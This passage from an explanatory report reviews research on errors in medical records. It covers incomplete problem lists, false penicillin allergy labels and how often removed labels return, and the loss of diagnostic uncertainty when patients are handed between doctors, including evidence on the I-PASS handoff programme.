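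The conditions on such a list are usually correct, but the list is usually incomplete. A doctor who assumes the patient has no other conditions may prescribe a drug that is unsafe for someone with an unlisted one. Omissions were also the most common type of error in the intensive care notes that Grattan and colleagues reviewed. Checking only for false statements would miss most of the errors in either kind of record.

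False entries were more common among the rarer conditions. The chart confirmed only 29 per cent of listed solid tumours without spread and 33 per cent of listed psychoses. These percentages are imprecise because few patients had the conditions, but a false entry for cancer or psychosis could affect a patient's care more than a missing entry for obesity.

The high figures for common conditions should also be treated with some caution, because King and colleagues compared one part of the record with another. Most of the notes came from templates that import the problem list, and the reviewers could see the list as they worked. A false entry could therefore have appeared in the notes and counted as confirmed, as "PE" probably would have for years.

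*Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows* (Xanthos, 2026) describes a study by Aaron and colleagues of 613 adults whom a physician had diagnosed with asthma. The investigators gradually withdrew their asthma drugs where necessary and tested their lungs. They ruled out current asthma in 203 people, or 33 per cent, and found that 12 participants had a serious heart or lung condition that doctors had mistaken for asthma. Where records of earlier testing were available, 44 per cent of the patients without current asthma had a documented test for blocked airflow, compared with 56 per cent of those with confirmed asthma.

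These patients differed from those in North Carolina, and some may once have had asthma and recovered. But a third is still far more than the 2 per cent of chronic lung disease entries that King and colleagues counted as false. Agreement within a record may be weak evidence that the diagnosis is still right.

### Prompts to complete the list

Wright and colleagues tested software at four US health systems to look for diagnoses missing from patients' problem lists. It searched laboratory results, prescriptions, procedures and visit codes for signs of 12 heart, lung and blood diseases. For example, a high level of a hormone that the strained heart releases suggests heart failure. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see a prompt suggesting the missing diagnosis or to see no prompt. For the second group, the software logged each prompt it would have displayed.

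Clinicians who saw the prompts added the diagnosis in 22.1 per cent of cases (63,777 of 288,832), compared with 2.3 per cent of comparable cases among those who did not see them. After adjustment for earlier differences, the group with prompts added 4.6 times as many of these diagnoses to problem lists overall.

At the one site where the researchers measured quality of care, the prompts made no significant difference to measures such as cholesterol testing and blood pressure control. Wright and colleagues suggest that too many gaps may have remained, that the measures may have been poor, or that the link between the list and good care may be weaker than they had assumed. Clinicians also ignored or declined most prompts. In a separate study, paying residents $1.45 per chart to check whether patients had lost their spleen was at least twice as effective as a prompt.

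The prompts could only add entries. A clinician could reply that the patient did not have the disease, which stopped the prompt from returning but removed nothing from the list. The trial measured only accepted prompts, added diagnoses and quality of care, so it did not establish how many of the new entries were correct. The researchers had designed the software to make few false suggestions, but a busy clinician could still accept one.

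Nobody appears to have run a comparable trial of removing false diagnoses. Senior and colleagues report that the clean-up tools in their record system handle one patient at a time, and that attempts to redesign the list or retrain its users have had limited success. Their project sorted entries by specialty, which makes a long list easier to read but leaves the false entries on it.

False entries are also harder for software to find than missing ones. A metformin prescription and a high blood sugar reading together are good evidence that a patient has diabetes. The lack of such evidence is a weaker sign that a listed diagnosis is wrong, because the patient's disease may be well controlled or the tests may have been done elsewhere. Someone usually has to question or examine the patient to confirm the error.

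### Why most penicillin allergy entries are wrong

Penicillin allergy is the best measured case of a wrong entry because a doctor can give the patient penicillin under supervision and check for a reaction. About one in ten people in the United States has the allergy on record. Molloy and colleagues estimate that more than 95 per cent of them can take penicillin without a reaction. In a 2022 review, *Antibiotic Allergy De-Labeling*, Doña, Labella and colleagues report that testing ruled out allergy in more than 70 to 80 per cent of adults and more than 90 per cent of children.

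At least 75 per cent of these entries date from the first three years of life, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *World first clinical trial to help millions with penicillin allergies* (VUMC News, 2023). Typically, a child with an infection takes an antibiotic and develops a rash, which a virus may have caused. Other entries record side effects such as nausea. The recorded details are often unreliable too. AJMC's *Misalignment Between EHR Penicillin Allergy Flags, Allergist Assessments* (2026) reports that the main symptom in the record matched the allergist's assessment in only 50.9 per cent of cases.

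Some entries were correct when they were made. Hagiya cites evidence that about half of people with a true immediate-type penicillin allergy lose it within five years, and nearly 80 per cent within ten. A patient who tolerates penicillin today may therefore have been allergic as a child. An allergy test can show whether the warning still applies, but not whether the original doctor was mistaken.

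A wrong allergy entry leads doctors to choose other antibiotics, which may work less well or kill a wider range of bacteria. Doña and colleagues cite research linking the label to longer hospital stays and 23.4 per cent more infections with *Clostridium difficile*, which causes severe diarrhoea. The label may not be the cause, because patients who have it may differ from others in their health. Frequent false warnings may also lead doctors to ignore true ones. In research that Molloy and colleagues review, doctors overrode more than 80 per cent of drug allergy warnings, including over 70 per cent of those about potentially life-threatening immune reactions.

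### How de-labelling works

De-labelling means removing a drug allergy entry after the history or a test shows that it is wrong. For a penicillin allergy, a clinician first asks what happened, when, and whether the patient has taken penicillin since. Sometimes this is enough, for instance if the only symptom was nausea. Otherwise, a short questionnaire such as PEN-FAST, which scores four features of the history, can identify patients at low risk. Of the patients who scored below three on PEN-FAST, 96.3 per cent later tested negative.

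The usual next step has been a skin test. A clinician pricks the forearm with a small amount of the drug and, if nothing happens, injects a little into the skin. Doña and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of 105 studies in which skin tests detected only 30.7 per cent of true allergies, but were negative in 96.8 per cent of patients who tolerated the drug. If 5 in every 100 patients are truly allergic, a negative result is right about 96 per cent of the time. Assuming that nobody is allergic would be right 95 per cent of the time, so a negative result adds little.

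The reference test is a drug challenge, in which the patient takes penicillin under observation with rescue medicines at hand. Doctors do not offer it to people who have had life-threatening reactions. PALACE, a randomised trial in low-risk patients, compared going straight to an oral challenge with doing a skin test first. AAAAI's *PROPELing risk-stratified penicillin allergy delabeling into sustainable inpatient programs* (2025), a summary by the American academy of allergy specialists, reports that about one in 200 low-risk patients gets a rash from the challenge.

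Xanthos summarises two other randomised trials of whether de-labelling changes care. One of them, ALABAMA, enrolled 823 adults whose British primary care records listed a penicillin allergy. One group received an allergy assessment, support in changing their behaviour and an updated record, while the other received usual care. Doctors later prescribed a first-choice penicillin to 72 of 401 people in the first group and 14 of 410 in the second. Treatment failed about as often in both groups, with no significant difference. After the pandemic disrupted the trial, the investigators had changed its main outcome to prescribing.

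PROPEL introduced staff training and record tools in 12 hospital units, covering 2,052 adults. Staff removed the penicillin allergy entry before discharge for 45 of 1,018 patients with the programme and 31 of 1,034 without it. After adjustment, the programme roughly doubled the odds of removal, but more than 95 per cent of patients went home with the entry. Penicillin use did not differ significantly between the groups during the stay or at three and eighteen months.

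Reaching patients is a large part of the difficulty in removing wrong entries. In *Outpatient penicillin allergy de-labeling in primary care*, two clinics sent messages to 1,284 patients listed as allergic to penicillin. Only 87 completed testing, and 84 of them tested negative. The clinics removed the label from 110 patients (8.6 per cent), some of whom had tested negative elsewhere years before, but nobody had updated the clinic's record.

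An allergy entry sometimes stays on the list even after the patient tests negative. Molloy and colleagues cite a study in which 28 per cent of patients who passed an oral challenge still had the entry. Another hospital introduced an alert that appeared 24 hours after the test if nobody had changed the list. The share of entries that staff updated or removed rose from 51 to 67 per cent, which still left a third unchanged.

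### How often removed entries return

Reinstatement is the return of a wrong entry after someone has removed it. *Risk of Redocumenting Penicillin Allergy in a Cohort of Patients* (Rimawi, Shah and Cook, 2013) followed 150 people with negative skin tests at a group of ten hospitals in North Carolina. Staff had removed penicillin from each patient's allergy list and noted the test in the same section. Within a year, 55 patients came back to one of the hospitals, and 20 of them had the allergy on record again. No new reaction appeared in records from the hospital, care homes or family doctors.

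The reinstated entries appear to have affected treatment. None of the 20 patients received a beta-lactam, the family of antibiotics that includes penicillin, except for one distantly related drug that doctors often use in allergic patients. Of the other 35 patients, 22 received a beta-lactam without ill effects.

*Penicillin allergy reinstatement in a cohort of patients previously delabeled* (Monday, Goteti et al., 2022) examined the records of 81 people after a specialist nurse practitioner had removed their penicillin allergy entry. The entry returned in 19 cases, half of them within 94 days. Only one of these patients had reacted to the drug. In 18 cases, the person who restored the entry did not mention the earlier assessment. Clinicians then repeated the allergy in a median of 17 notes per patient, so the allergy list also became a source for further copying.

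In a more recent cohort by Shi and colleagues (2026), which Xanthos describes, clinicians removed the allergy labels of 117 of 141 patients. Of the 88 with complete follow-up, 15 had the wrong entry again within twelve months, although the clinicians shared an integrated record system. In *Risk of Self-Reported Penicillin Allergy Despite Removal of Penicillin Allergy Label* (Copaescu, Vogrin and colleagues, 2024), the PALACE researchers instead asked patients six months later whether they were allergic.

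| Study | Patients followed | Allergy returned | Time since removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rimawi and colleagues | 55 who came back to hospital, out of 150 | 20 (36%) | Within about a year |
| Monday and colleagues | 81 | 19 (23%) | 8 to 16 months |
| Shi and colleagues, in Xanthos | 88 with complete follow-up, out of 117 | 15 (17%) | 12 months |
| PALACE follow-up | 351, out of 377 | 23 (7%), by the patient's own account | 6 months |

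Much of the variation comes from which patients each study counted. Rimawi and colleagues looked only at patients who returned to hospital, and each return gave staff another chance to restore the entry. If none of the other 95 patients had it restored, the rate for all 150 would be 13 per cent. The true rate is unknown because the researchers did not check those 95 patients' records. Monday and colleagues also found that patients with a reinstated allergy were more likely to have been readmitted.

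The patients' health mattered too. Of the 20 North Carolina patients whose entry returned, half had dementia, 16 were acutely confused, and three-quarters lived in care homes. Only one of the 35 whose entry stayed off had dementia. Such ill patients may be unable to tell a nurse that they passed a test. By contrast, Internal Medicine Iowa's *Relabeling of penicillin drug allergy after evaluation in a drug allergy clinic* (2021) reports a relabeling rate of only 5.3 per cent. Patients who attend a specialist clinic are probably healthier, and they hear the result from someone whose job is to explain it.

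Olans and colleagues give a much higher range, reporting from a commentary that 36 to 49 per cent of de-labelled inpatients have the allergy restored within a year. The lower figure matches the 20 of 55 in North Carolina, but they omit the condition that those patients had returned to hospital. The 35.7 per cent from Singh and colleagues was similarly quoted without its condition. The original cohorts described here do not support the upper end of the range.

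Molloy and colleagues, by contrast, say that between 6.6 and 7.5 per cent of patients are wrongly re-labelled. The lower figure matches the share of PALACE patients who still called themselves allergic. If it came from there, it describes patients' beliefs, not their records. Across the studies, between one in twenty and one in four entries appear to return within about a year, more often among frail patients who are frequently in hospital.

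### How a removed entry gets back

Nurses restored 10 of the 19 entries that Monday and colleagues studied, and medical assistants restored 7. These staff often ask about allergies when a patient arrives. If the patient says "penicillin" out of habit, or a transfer sheet lists it, the safe response is to add it to the record. In the North Carolina hospitals, staff generally reviewed the allergy list only during triage in the emergency department.

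The design of the list makes the mistake easier. Rimawi and colleagues note that record systems usually have no way to record that a patient does not have an allergy. Once someone deletes the entry, a patient who tested negative has the same list as one who was never asked. The man with "PE" was better protected in this respect, because his record stated that he had never had an embolism.

Wrong entries can also come back from copies held elsewhere. Of the 55 patients who returned to hospital in North Carolina, 21 lived in care homes, and all 21 care-home records still listed the allergy. The hospital team had not told the homes or the family doctors about the negative tests. When a resident next went to hospital, the home could pass on the old entry.

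Telling other organisations about a correction helps only if they act on it. Powell, Hearsey and colleagues (2026) followed such messages in *Outcomes of a penicillin allergy de-labelling implementation intervention in a UK hospital*. According to Xanthos, 138 patients had the penicillin allergy label removed in hospital but still had it in their family doctor's record. Hospital staff documented a request to change 94 of these records, and the practices updated 42. The correction is known to have reached 30 per cent of the 138 records.

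A German pilot, *Penicillin allergy delabeling in a German University Hospital*, asked family doctors about patients whose penicillin allergy label had been removed eight months earlier. Only 13 doctors replied. Five said that they had received no discharge letter, and five that the letter did not mention the removal. The researchers checked the hospital's files and could confirm that the information was missing in only one case, so some of the doctors had probably not received the letter or not read it. Ten of the 13 practices recorded no penicillin allergy, but in nine of those the doctor had never known about the label, so their correct records do not show that the correction reached them.

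Pharmacies keep copies as well. AAAAI's *Following Patient Penicillin Allergy De-labeling, Pharmacy Records Aren't Always Updated* describes 78 patients who received a wallet card after their penicillin allergy label was removed. Their clinicians also wrote to each patient's doctor and pharmacy, but some pharmacies still did not update their records.

Deleted entries can also return when record systems exchange data. Molloy and colleagues explain that software imports allergies from other health systems and prompts a clinician to decide whether to add them. The clinician sees what looks like a new allergy, with no sign that a colleague deleted the same one last month. Hagiya describes the same problem when hospitals merge records without checking them. Neither gives a figure for how often this happens. Entries also returned in Shi and colleagues' cohort, even though its integrated system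 used one shared record.

Finally, the patient may still believe they are allergic. In the PALACE follow-up, 23 of 351 patients called themselves allergic and 34 said they avoided penicillin. Eleven of the 23 had reported an adverse event in the five days after the challenge, seven had a new one later, and five had no reaction. *Persistence of Penicillin-Allergy De-labeling*, Cluck's short review of the study for clinicians, notes that 17 of the 23 had taken an antibiotic during the six months of follow-up. A new course of treatment may revive an old worry or cause a symptom that the patient takes for an allergy.

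### What reduced reinstatement

Few researchers have compared ways to keep a disproved allergy from returning to a patient's record. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports on a project that combined counselling by a pharmacist, documentation in the record, alerts, wallet cards and further counselling after discharge. In the largest subgroup, 98 patients received counselling from a pharmacist when they tested negative, and staff documented the result. Fourteen of these patients (14.3 per cent) later had the allergy restored to their records. One of the clinicians involved said that counselling and documentation clearly helped, but the numbers were too small to show which measure worked best.

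How patients lose the label may also affect whether it returns. Monday and colleagues found that labels were reinstated more often when removed on history alone than when removed after a skin test and oral challenge. They suggest that tested patients are less likely to keep reporting the allergy. But patients chose their method rather than being assigned one at random, so other differences between them could explain the result.

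Some hospitals have changed the record itself. One team built an alert that appears when someone tries to re-enter an allergy that a colleague has deleted. The alert shows the earlier decision to the person about to reverse it, which did not happen in 18 of the 19 cases that Monday and colleagues found. Rimawi and colleagues began listing negative skin tests under "other allergy", where staff would see them, and promptly telling care homes and family doctors about the results. Neither team reported a measured effect on reinstatement.

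Olans and colleagues doubt that deleting an allergy entry can work while other copies exist. They want every penicillin warning to show the patient's history of taking the drug beside the alleged allergy, with a link to the details. They also propose a diagnostic code for people who have tolerated penicillin, which could pass between record systems as the allergy entry does now. If a deleted entry returned, the record would then include evidence against it. Nobody has tested the proposal, and a doctor who overrides most warnings may not read a longer one.

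Hagiya suggests that unverified entries should expire unless somebody confirms them within a set period. This would deal with entries that no one is responsible for, but it would also delete some true ones. A real allergy may go unconfirmed for years because doctors avoid the drug. Hagiya therefore wants entries to be reviewed before they are removed.

Some reinstatements are correct. In *PEN-DEL*, a project with older hospital patients, 24 people lost the allergy label. A week after the challenge, one of them developed tightness in the ribs and then an itchy rash across the back. The team restored the label with a description of the reaction and told the patient's family doctor and pharmacy.

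## What is lost when one team hands a patient to another

When the PEN-DEL team restored an allergy label, they described the reaction. A doctor who receives a patient with "gastritis" needs similar detail, because the doctor cannot tell from the word alone how sure the sender was or what else might explain the pain.

### What a handoff should carry

Kshatri proposes that a handoff from the emergency department should give the most likely diagnosis, the main alternatives and the degree of uncertainty. It should also describe how ill the patient was before treatment, mention any high-risk drugs and state which changes should prompt a call to a senior doctor. For each pending test, the ward needs to know why it matters and who will act on the result. "CT abdomen pending" omits both, so Kshatri's fuller version adds that the scan is meant to rule out a blocked, infected kidney and that the ward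 should call a urologist if it shows a blockage.

The 60-year-old man with upper abdominal pain could reach the ward with either of these sentences:

- **Without the uncertainty:** "Sixty-year-old man with gastritis, comfortable after treatment, for admission."
- **With the uncertainty:** "Sixty-year-old man with upper abdominal pain, probably gastritis, but we have not excluded a heart attack; his second troponin is due at ten tonight, and the ward resident must check it and call cardiology if it is high or the pain returns."

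Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Both sentences are invented, though the second builds on wording that Kshatri suggests. The second takes perhaps ten seconds longer to say, but a doctor who heard only the first may give the man another antacid if his pain returns at midnight.

The uncertainty in a diagnosis can be lost between teams without anyone lying or reasoning badly. Suppose an emergency physician thinks gastritis is likely and a heart attack possible. The physician phones the ward and says "probably gastritis". The bed request has room for one diagnosis, so somebody enters "gastritis". The night doctor copies the entry onto the patient list, which the day team reads. An AI system summarizing the notes could also drop the "probably". Someone who reads only the list or the summary cannot tell whether the first writer was sure or just being brief,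 and has to ask that person or check the original evidence.

Even if the word "probably" is passed on, the receiver may misunderstand it. *Frequency of medical students' language expressing implicit uncertainty in simulated handovers* cites research showing that people vary widely in how they express uncertainty, which can cause misunderstandings, and evidence that physicians rarely admit uncertainty and tend to conceal it. Specifying a test, its time, and the doctor responsible for it leaves less room for interpretation than saying "probably".

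### How often doctors record their doubts

*The diagnostic certainty levels of junior clinicians* (Chen, Nagendran and colleagues, 2020) examined 850 assessments from the Royal London Hospital in March 2019. Doctors below consultant grade wrote them about patients the emergency department had referred to the medical team.

| What the doctor wrote | Assessments | No uncertainty expressed |
|---|---|---|
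| A single diagnosis | 420 | 309 (74%) |
| More than one diagnosis | 430 | 84 (20%) |

Overall, 46 per cent of the assessments expressed no uncertainty. Some of those doctors were no doubt right to be sure, and the researchers did not check which diagnoses were correct. But the comparison suggests that doctors who settle on one diagnosis usually do not record how confident they are, so the next reader cannot tell a firm diagnosis from a guess.

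Doctors can also show uncertainty by naming a symptom instead of a disease. In London, 67 of the 420 single diagnoses were a symptom or physical sign. *Emergency Medicine Resident Perceptions About the Need for Increased Training* cites an estimate that at least 37 per cent of patients sent home from emergency departments leave with this kind of diagnosis, such as "chest pain". "Upper abdominal pain" would have been a safer label for the man with "gastritis", because it would have left the cause open.

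*Diagnostic Discordance, Uncertainty, and Treatment Ambiguity in Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, by Jones, Chapman and colleagues, examined patients at 115 US hospitals for military veterans. According to HealthDay's *Discordant Pneumonia Diagnosis From Presentation to Discharge Common*, 58 per cent of emergency notes and 48 per cent of discharge notes expressed uncertainty. The drop might mean that tests had settled some cases, or that some doubts had disappeared from the notes without being resolved. To tell which, researchers would need to follow each patient's stated doubt from one note to the next and check what evidence arrived in between.

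Less is known about spoken communication. *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty* describes a study in which US medical residents spoke to actors playing patients with no clear diagnosis, and 28 per cent of the residents never discussed the uncertainty. They might be franker with a colleague, but *Association Between Physician Handoffs and Major Adverse Outcomes in the Emergency Department* (Adadja, Mokhtari and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that 30 to 45 per cent of emergency department handoffs omit essential information.

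### How often the diagnosis changes

Losing the uncertainty about a first diagnosis matters most when that diagnosis is wrong. *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis* (Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues, 2026) followed 515 patients whom emergency physicians at a hospital in Fribourg, Switzerland, admitted to internal medicine wards. The study compared each emergency diagnosis with the diagnosis at discharge, or on day 28 if the patient was still in hospital, and found a discrepancy in 52 patients (10.1 per cent). Half of these diagnoses were wrong, and the other half were missed or delayed.

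Ackfeld and colleagues used a lenient definition. They accepted an emergency diagnosis if it explained the patient's main complaint and overlooked no warning signs, even if the discharge diagnosis was different. They also excused missed diagnoses that nobody could reasonably have made at the time. The sample may not represent the hospital, since it included only 515 of 3,971 eligible admissions, and five physicians supplied about half of the cases.

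The emergency physicians had also rated the difficulty of each diagnosis from 1 to 5. Each extra point raised the odds of a discrepancy by 42 per cent after adjustment for other factors. This result is tentative because difficulty did not significantly predict discrepancies without that adjustment. If it holds, the sender's sense of difficulty is useful information that a bare diagnosis leaves out.

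In *The discrepancy between admission and discharge diagnoses*, Fatima, Shamim and colleagues (2021) compared diagnoses at three points in 537 admissions to a university hospital in Karachi. They counted a change between related diagnoses, such as from "metabolic acidosis" to "diabetic ketoacidosis", as a partial match, and a change from meningitis to viral fever as a mismatch.

| Physicians compared | Full match | Partial match | Mismatch | Not applicable (planned admission) |
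|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency and admitting | 146 (27.2%) | 243 (45.3%) | 104 (19.4%) | 44 (8.2%) |
| Admitting and discharging | 344 (64.1%) | 175 (32.6%) | 18 (3.4%) | 0 |
| Emergency and discharging | 136 (25.3%) | 257 (47.9%) | 100 (18.6%) | 44 (8.2%) |

Most complete changes in diagnosis had happened by the time the admitting physician wrote their own. Later physicians often refined that diagnosis but seldom replaced it. Among patients whose diagnosis changed partly between admission and discharge, 13.7 per cent died in hospital, compared with 5.8 per cent of those whose diagnosis stayed the same. Complicated illnesses may explain both the changes and the deaths.

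Rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers count different things. *Diagnostic consistency between admission and discharge of pediatric cases* compared the first four digits of diagnostic codes for 5,381 children at a Chinese hospital and found that 49.2 per cent did not match. A computer can make that comparison quickly, but the result does not distinguish a mistake from a change of wording or a more precise diagnosis. In *Acute kidney injury as a risk factor for diagnostic discrepancy*, 28 older inpatients (14.9 per cent) had a discrepancy. In 13 of the 28, the change need not have involved an error, because 10 had a diagnosis that became more specific and three developed a complication in hospital.

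University of Utah Health's *Hospital pneumonia diagnoses are uncertain* (2024) reports that pneumonia diagnoses changed more than half the time, counting both those added and those dropped. HealthDay reports that 36 per cent of patients initially diagnosed with pneumonia no longer had the diagnosis at discharge, and that among patients who left with the diagnosis and had an early chest image supporting it, 33 per cent had not received it at first.

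When doctors recognised pneumonia only later, 14.4 per cent of patients died within 30 days, compared with 10.6 per cent of those diagnosed with pneumonia throughout. CIDRAP's *VA study finds diagnostic uncertainty is common with pneumonia* adds that 22 per cent of the late-diagnosed group received antibiotics late. This group was also more severely ill, so the delay may not account for the extra deaths.

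### Two explanations for later agreement

In Karachi, emergency and admitting physicians' diagnoses differed in 19.4 per cent of cases, but admitting and discharging physicians' diagnoses differed in only 3.4 per cent. The admitting physicians may usually have been right because they had more time and test results, or diagnostic momentum may have kept later physicians from correcting wrong diagnoses.

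A small calculation shows why the 3.4 per cent fits both explanations. Let *e* be the share of admitting diagnoses that are wrong, and *c* the chance that someone corrects a wrong one before discharge. If nobody replaces a correct diagnosis with a wrong one, the share of diagnoses that change by discharge is *e × c*.

| | Wrong at admission (*e*) | Chance of correction (*c*) | Changed by discharge | Still wrong at discharge |
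|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good diagnoses, careful review | 4% | 85% | 3.4% | 0.6% |
| Poor diagnoses, strong momentum | 17% | 20% | 3.4% | 13.6% |

The values of *e* and *c* are invented. A researcher who sees only the changes could not tell these two hospitals apart, even though the second sends home more than twenty times as many patients with a wrong diagnosis.

Some of the agreement in Karachi has a simpler explanation. The same physician admitted and discharged 250 of the 537 patients, so any agreement in those cases was with the physician's own earlier diagnosis. Fatima and colleagues looked for causes only of the differences between emergency and discharging physicians, so they did not report whether the 18 later mismatches were more common when a new physician took over.

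A more encouraging result from Fribourg has the same ambiguity. The odds of a discrepancy were 70 per cent lower when a specialist from another department had seen the patient in the emergency department. Specialists may diagnose more accurately, and colleagues also call them for obvious cases, such as a clear stroke. But Ackfeld and colleagues point out that ward doctors may be less willing to challenge an expert, in which case some of the apparent accuracy would be diagnostic momentum. They also note that a patient can improve with supportive care and go home under a wrong diagnosis, which their method would count as agreement.

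To separate accuracy from momentum, researchers need a standard that does not depend on what earlier doctors wrote. The penicillin challenges and the lung tests for asthma provided one for stored entries. *Comparing clinical assessments of pneumonia to bronchoalveolar lavage results* similarly compares intensive care clinicians' diagnoses with tests on fluid washed from the patient's lungs.

Many studies use weaker standards. *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department* scores emergency physicians against the discharge diagnosis, which it acknowledges is imperfect. A physician who correctly doubted a pneumonia that everyone else accepted would be scored as wrong. Expert panels can have the same problem if they see earlier opinions. In *Physician agreement on the diagnosis of sepsis in the intensive care unit*, the outside experts could see the local investigator's assessment,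 so the two judgements were not completely independent, as the researchers acknowledge.

A better study would apply an independent test to a random sample of patients, including those whose diagnosis never changed, to show how many wrong diagnoses had gone uncorrected. It would not prove that momentum was the cause, because a difficult disease can also mislead a doctor who starts afresh. Testing for momentum would also require some doctors to judge the same evidence without seeing the earlier diagnosis.

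### Emergency handoffs and deaths in Québec

If handoffs often lose important information, we might expect patients who go through more of them to do worse. Adadja and colleagues tested this with 21,136 emergency visits that ended in admission to one of five hospitals in Québec City between April 2016 and March 2017. In 50.6 per cent of visits, one emergency physician handed the patient to another at least once.

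After adjustment for factors such as age, other illnesses and urgency, the risk of dying in hospital was 1.11 times as high with a handoff as without one. The difference was not statistically significant, because the 95 per cent confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.94 to 1.30 and so included 1, which would mean equal risk. Admission to intensive care (1.06) and length of stay (1.01) also did not differ significantly.

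This result is evidence against a large average effect of handoffs on deaths, but a moderate effect remains possible. If 86 in every 1,000 patients died without a handoff, which is close to the overall death rate in the study, a ratio of 1.11 would mean about nine more deaths per 1,000 patients with one. The interval ranges from five fewer deaths to 26 more.

The two groups also differed greatly before adjustment. Patients without a handoff typically waited 2.4 hours between the emergency physician's assessment and the specialist's, while those with one waited 12.7 hours. The sickest patients reached a specialist quickly, which helps explain why the unadjusted death rate was higher without a handoff (9.4 per cent) than with one (7.8 per cent). The researchers gave most weight to patients who could plausibly have fallen into either group, and they adjusted for time spent in the emergency department.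 If a handoff prolongs that time, the adjustment may have removed some of the harm they were trying to measure.

The hospitals had not recorded handoffs, so the researchers inferred them from shift times. They counted a handoff if the patient's emergency care ran into a new shift and no specialist saw the patient within the first hour of that shift. They had no information about what the physicians told each other, so they could not distinguish careful handoffs from careless ones.

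The study also covers only handoffs between emergency physicians. Every patient, including those in the comparison group, went on to a hospital ward, so the study cannot show whether the handoff from the emergency department to the ward is dangerous. It did not measure diagnostic errors either, so a wrong diagnosis that caused weeks of unnecessary treatment but no death, intensive care or longer stay would not have affected the results.

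### When the new doctor examines the patient again

A handoff also brings in a doctor who has not yet committed to a diagnosis. The new doctor may ask a question the first one forgot, or examine the patient after the symptoms have become clearer. If some handoffs lose information and others lead to corrections, the average effect on deaths could be close to zero even though individual handoffs matter. This idea cannot be tested with the Québec data.

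The Karachi results give it some support. The admitting physician disagreed completely with the emergency physician in about one in five cases, and most of the changed diagnoses lasted until discharge. Mismatches between the emergency and final diagnoses were also more common when emergency staff had taken an incomplete history (26.6 per cent) than when the history was complete (17.0 per cent). The ward teams may have filled the gaps by questioning the patient again. New test results could also explain many of the changes.

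But a new doctor does not always re-examine the diagnosis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department in Karachi, the final diagnosis differed completely from the emergency one in 17.4 per cent of cases when the physician changed on the ward, and in 23.6 per cent when the same physician stayed. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign here that changing physicians led to more corrections.

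### The steps of I-PASS

Hospitals have tried to make handoffs more reliable by giving them a fixed structure. The best-studied programme is I-PASS, which a group of North American paediatricians developed for residents changing shifts. Its name is an acronym for its five steps, shown here for the man with abdominal pain.

| Step | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | "Stable now, but could get worse tonight" |
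| Patient summary | Events before admission, hospital course, current assessment and plan | "Upper abdominal pain since last night, probably gastritis" |
| Action list | Tasks for the next shift | "Check the second troponin at ten" |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong, and what to do then | "If the pain returns, repeat the heart tracing and call cardiology" |
| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver repeats the main points | "So I check the troponin at ten, and call cardiology if it is high" |

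The final step lets the sender notice a misunderstanding before leaving, but it does not test whether the diagnosis is right. If the sender says only "gastritis", the receiver can repeat it perfectly and both may feel reassured, even if the diagnosis is wrong.

The five-letter mnemonic is only a small part of the programme. Residents also attended a two-hour workshop and practised in simulations, and senior doctors observed their handoffs and gave feedback. Hospitals rebuilt their written handoff forms and used a campaign with posters and a logo to encourage people to keep using the programme.

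### The 2014 study and diagnostic errors

The main evidence for I-PASS comes from *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), a study of 10,740 admissions at nine paediatric residency programmes in the United States and Canada. Researchers compared six months before I-PASS was introduced with six months after.

| Outcome per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
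| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm from care | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Unpreventable harm from care | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Diagnostic errors | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |

Medical errors fell by 23 per cent and preventable harm by 30 per cent. Unpreventable harm, which better communication should not affect, hardly changed. Handoffs still took roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

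The study counted incorrect, delayed and omitted diagnoses, which fell from 184 to 111, a reduction in the rate of about 36 per cent. This is the most direct evidence that a structured handoff can reduce diagnostic errors. But the researchers treated breakdowns by type of error as exploratory, and did not establish whether the errors they counted had passed from one doctor to another. Errors in taking the history or examining the patient fell from 43 to none, a drop so complete that it may partly reflect a change in how reviewers classified errors.

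The study had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed to the improvement. The nurses who looked for errors knew whether the programme had started, although the two physicians who classified each suspected error did not. Results also varied between hospitals. At one, the error rate fell from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions, while at another it rose from 22.1 to 26.0, an increase that could have been due to chance. Three of the nine hospitals had no significant reduction, even though handoffs improved at all of them.

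The researchers scored written handoffs on nine items, including illness severity, a to-do list, contingency plans and dated laboratory results. No item asked for the degree of certainty or a list of alternative diagnoses, so a form could have earned full marks with "gastritis" written in its summary without qualification. A good contingency plan may convey some of that uncertainty, because "call cardiology if the pain returns" implies that the heart is still a concern. The study did not measure how often plans did this.

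### Later tests of I-PASS

Starmer, Spector and colleagues extended the I-PASS handoff programme to 32 hospitals, half of them with adult internal medicine units (*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, 2023). Before the programme began, 20 per cent of observed spoken handoffs and 10 per cent of written ones usually or always included all five elements. Six months or more after the launch, 66 per cent of spoken handoffs and 74 per cent of written ones did.

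Each month the researchers asked residents how many of their patients had suffered harm because of a poor handoff. Reports of major harm fell from 1.7 to 0.9 per resident per year of service, and reports of minor harm fell from 17.5 to 9.3. These reductions of 47 per cent are uncertain because the residents knew about the programme, about four in ten surveys went unanswered, and there was again no comparison group. The study did not measure diagnostic errors separately.

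Several of the researchers hold shares or stock options in a company that trains hospitals to use I-PASS. They report that they designed the study before the company existed, and that statisticians with no connection to the company analysed the data.

Smaller projects have mostly confirmed that the programme makes handoffs more complete. At a hospital in Sudan, *Evaluating the Quality of Patient Handoff Communication in the Department of Medicine* found that 21.6 per cent of handoffs included illness severity before training and more than two-thirds did afterwards. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, reviewed 705 electronic handoffs and found that eight of nine elements were still markedly better after 18 months, but that readmissions had not changed significantly.

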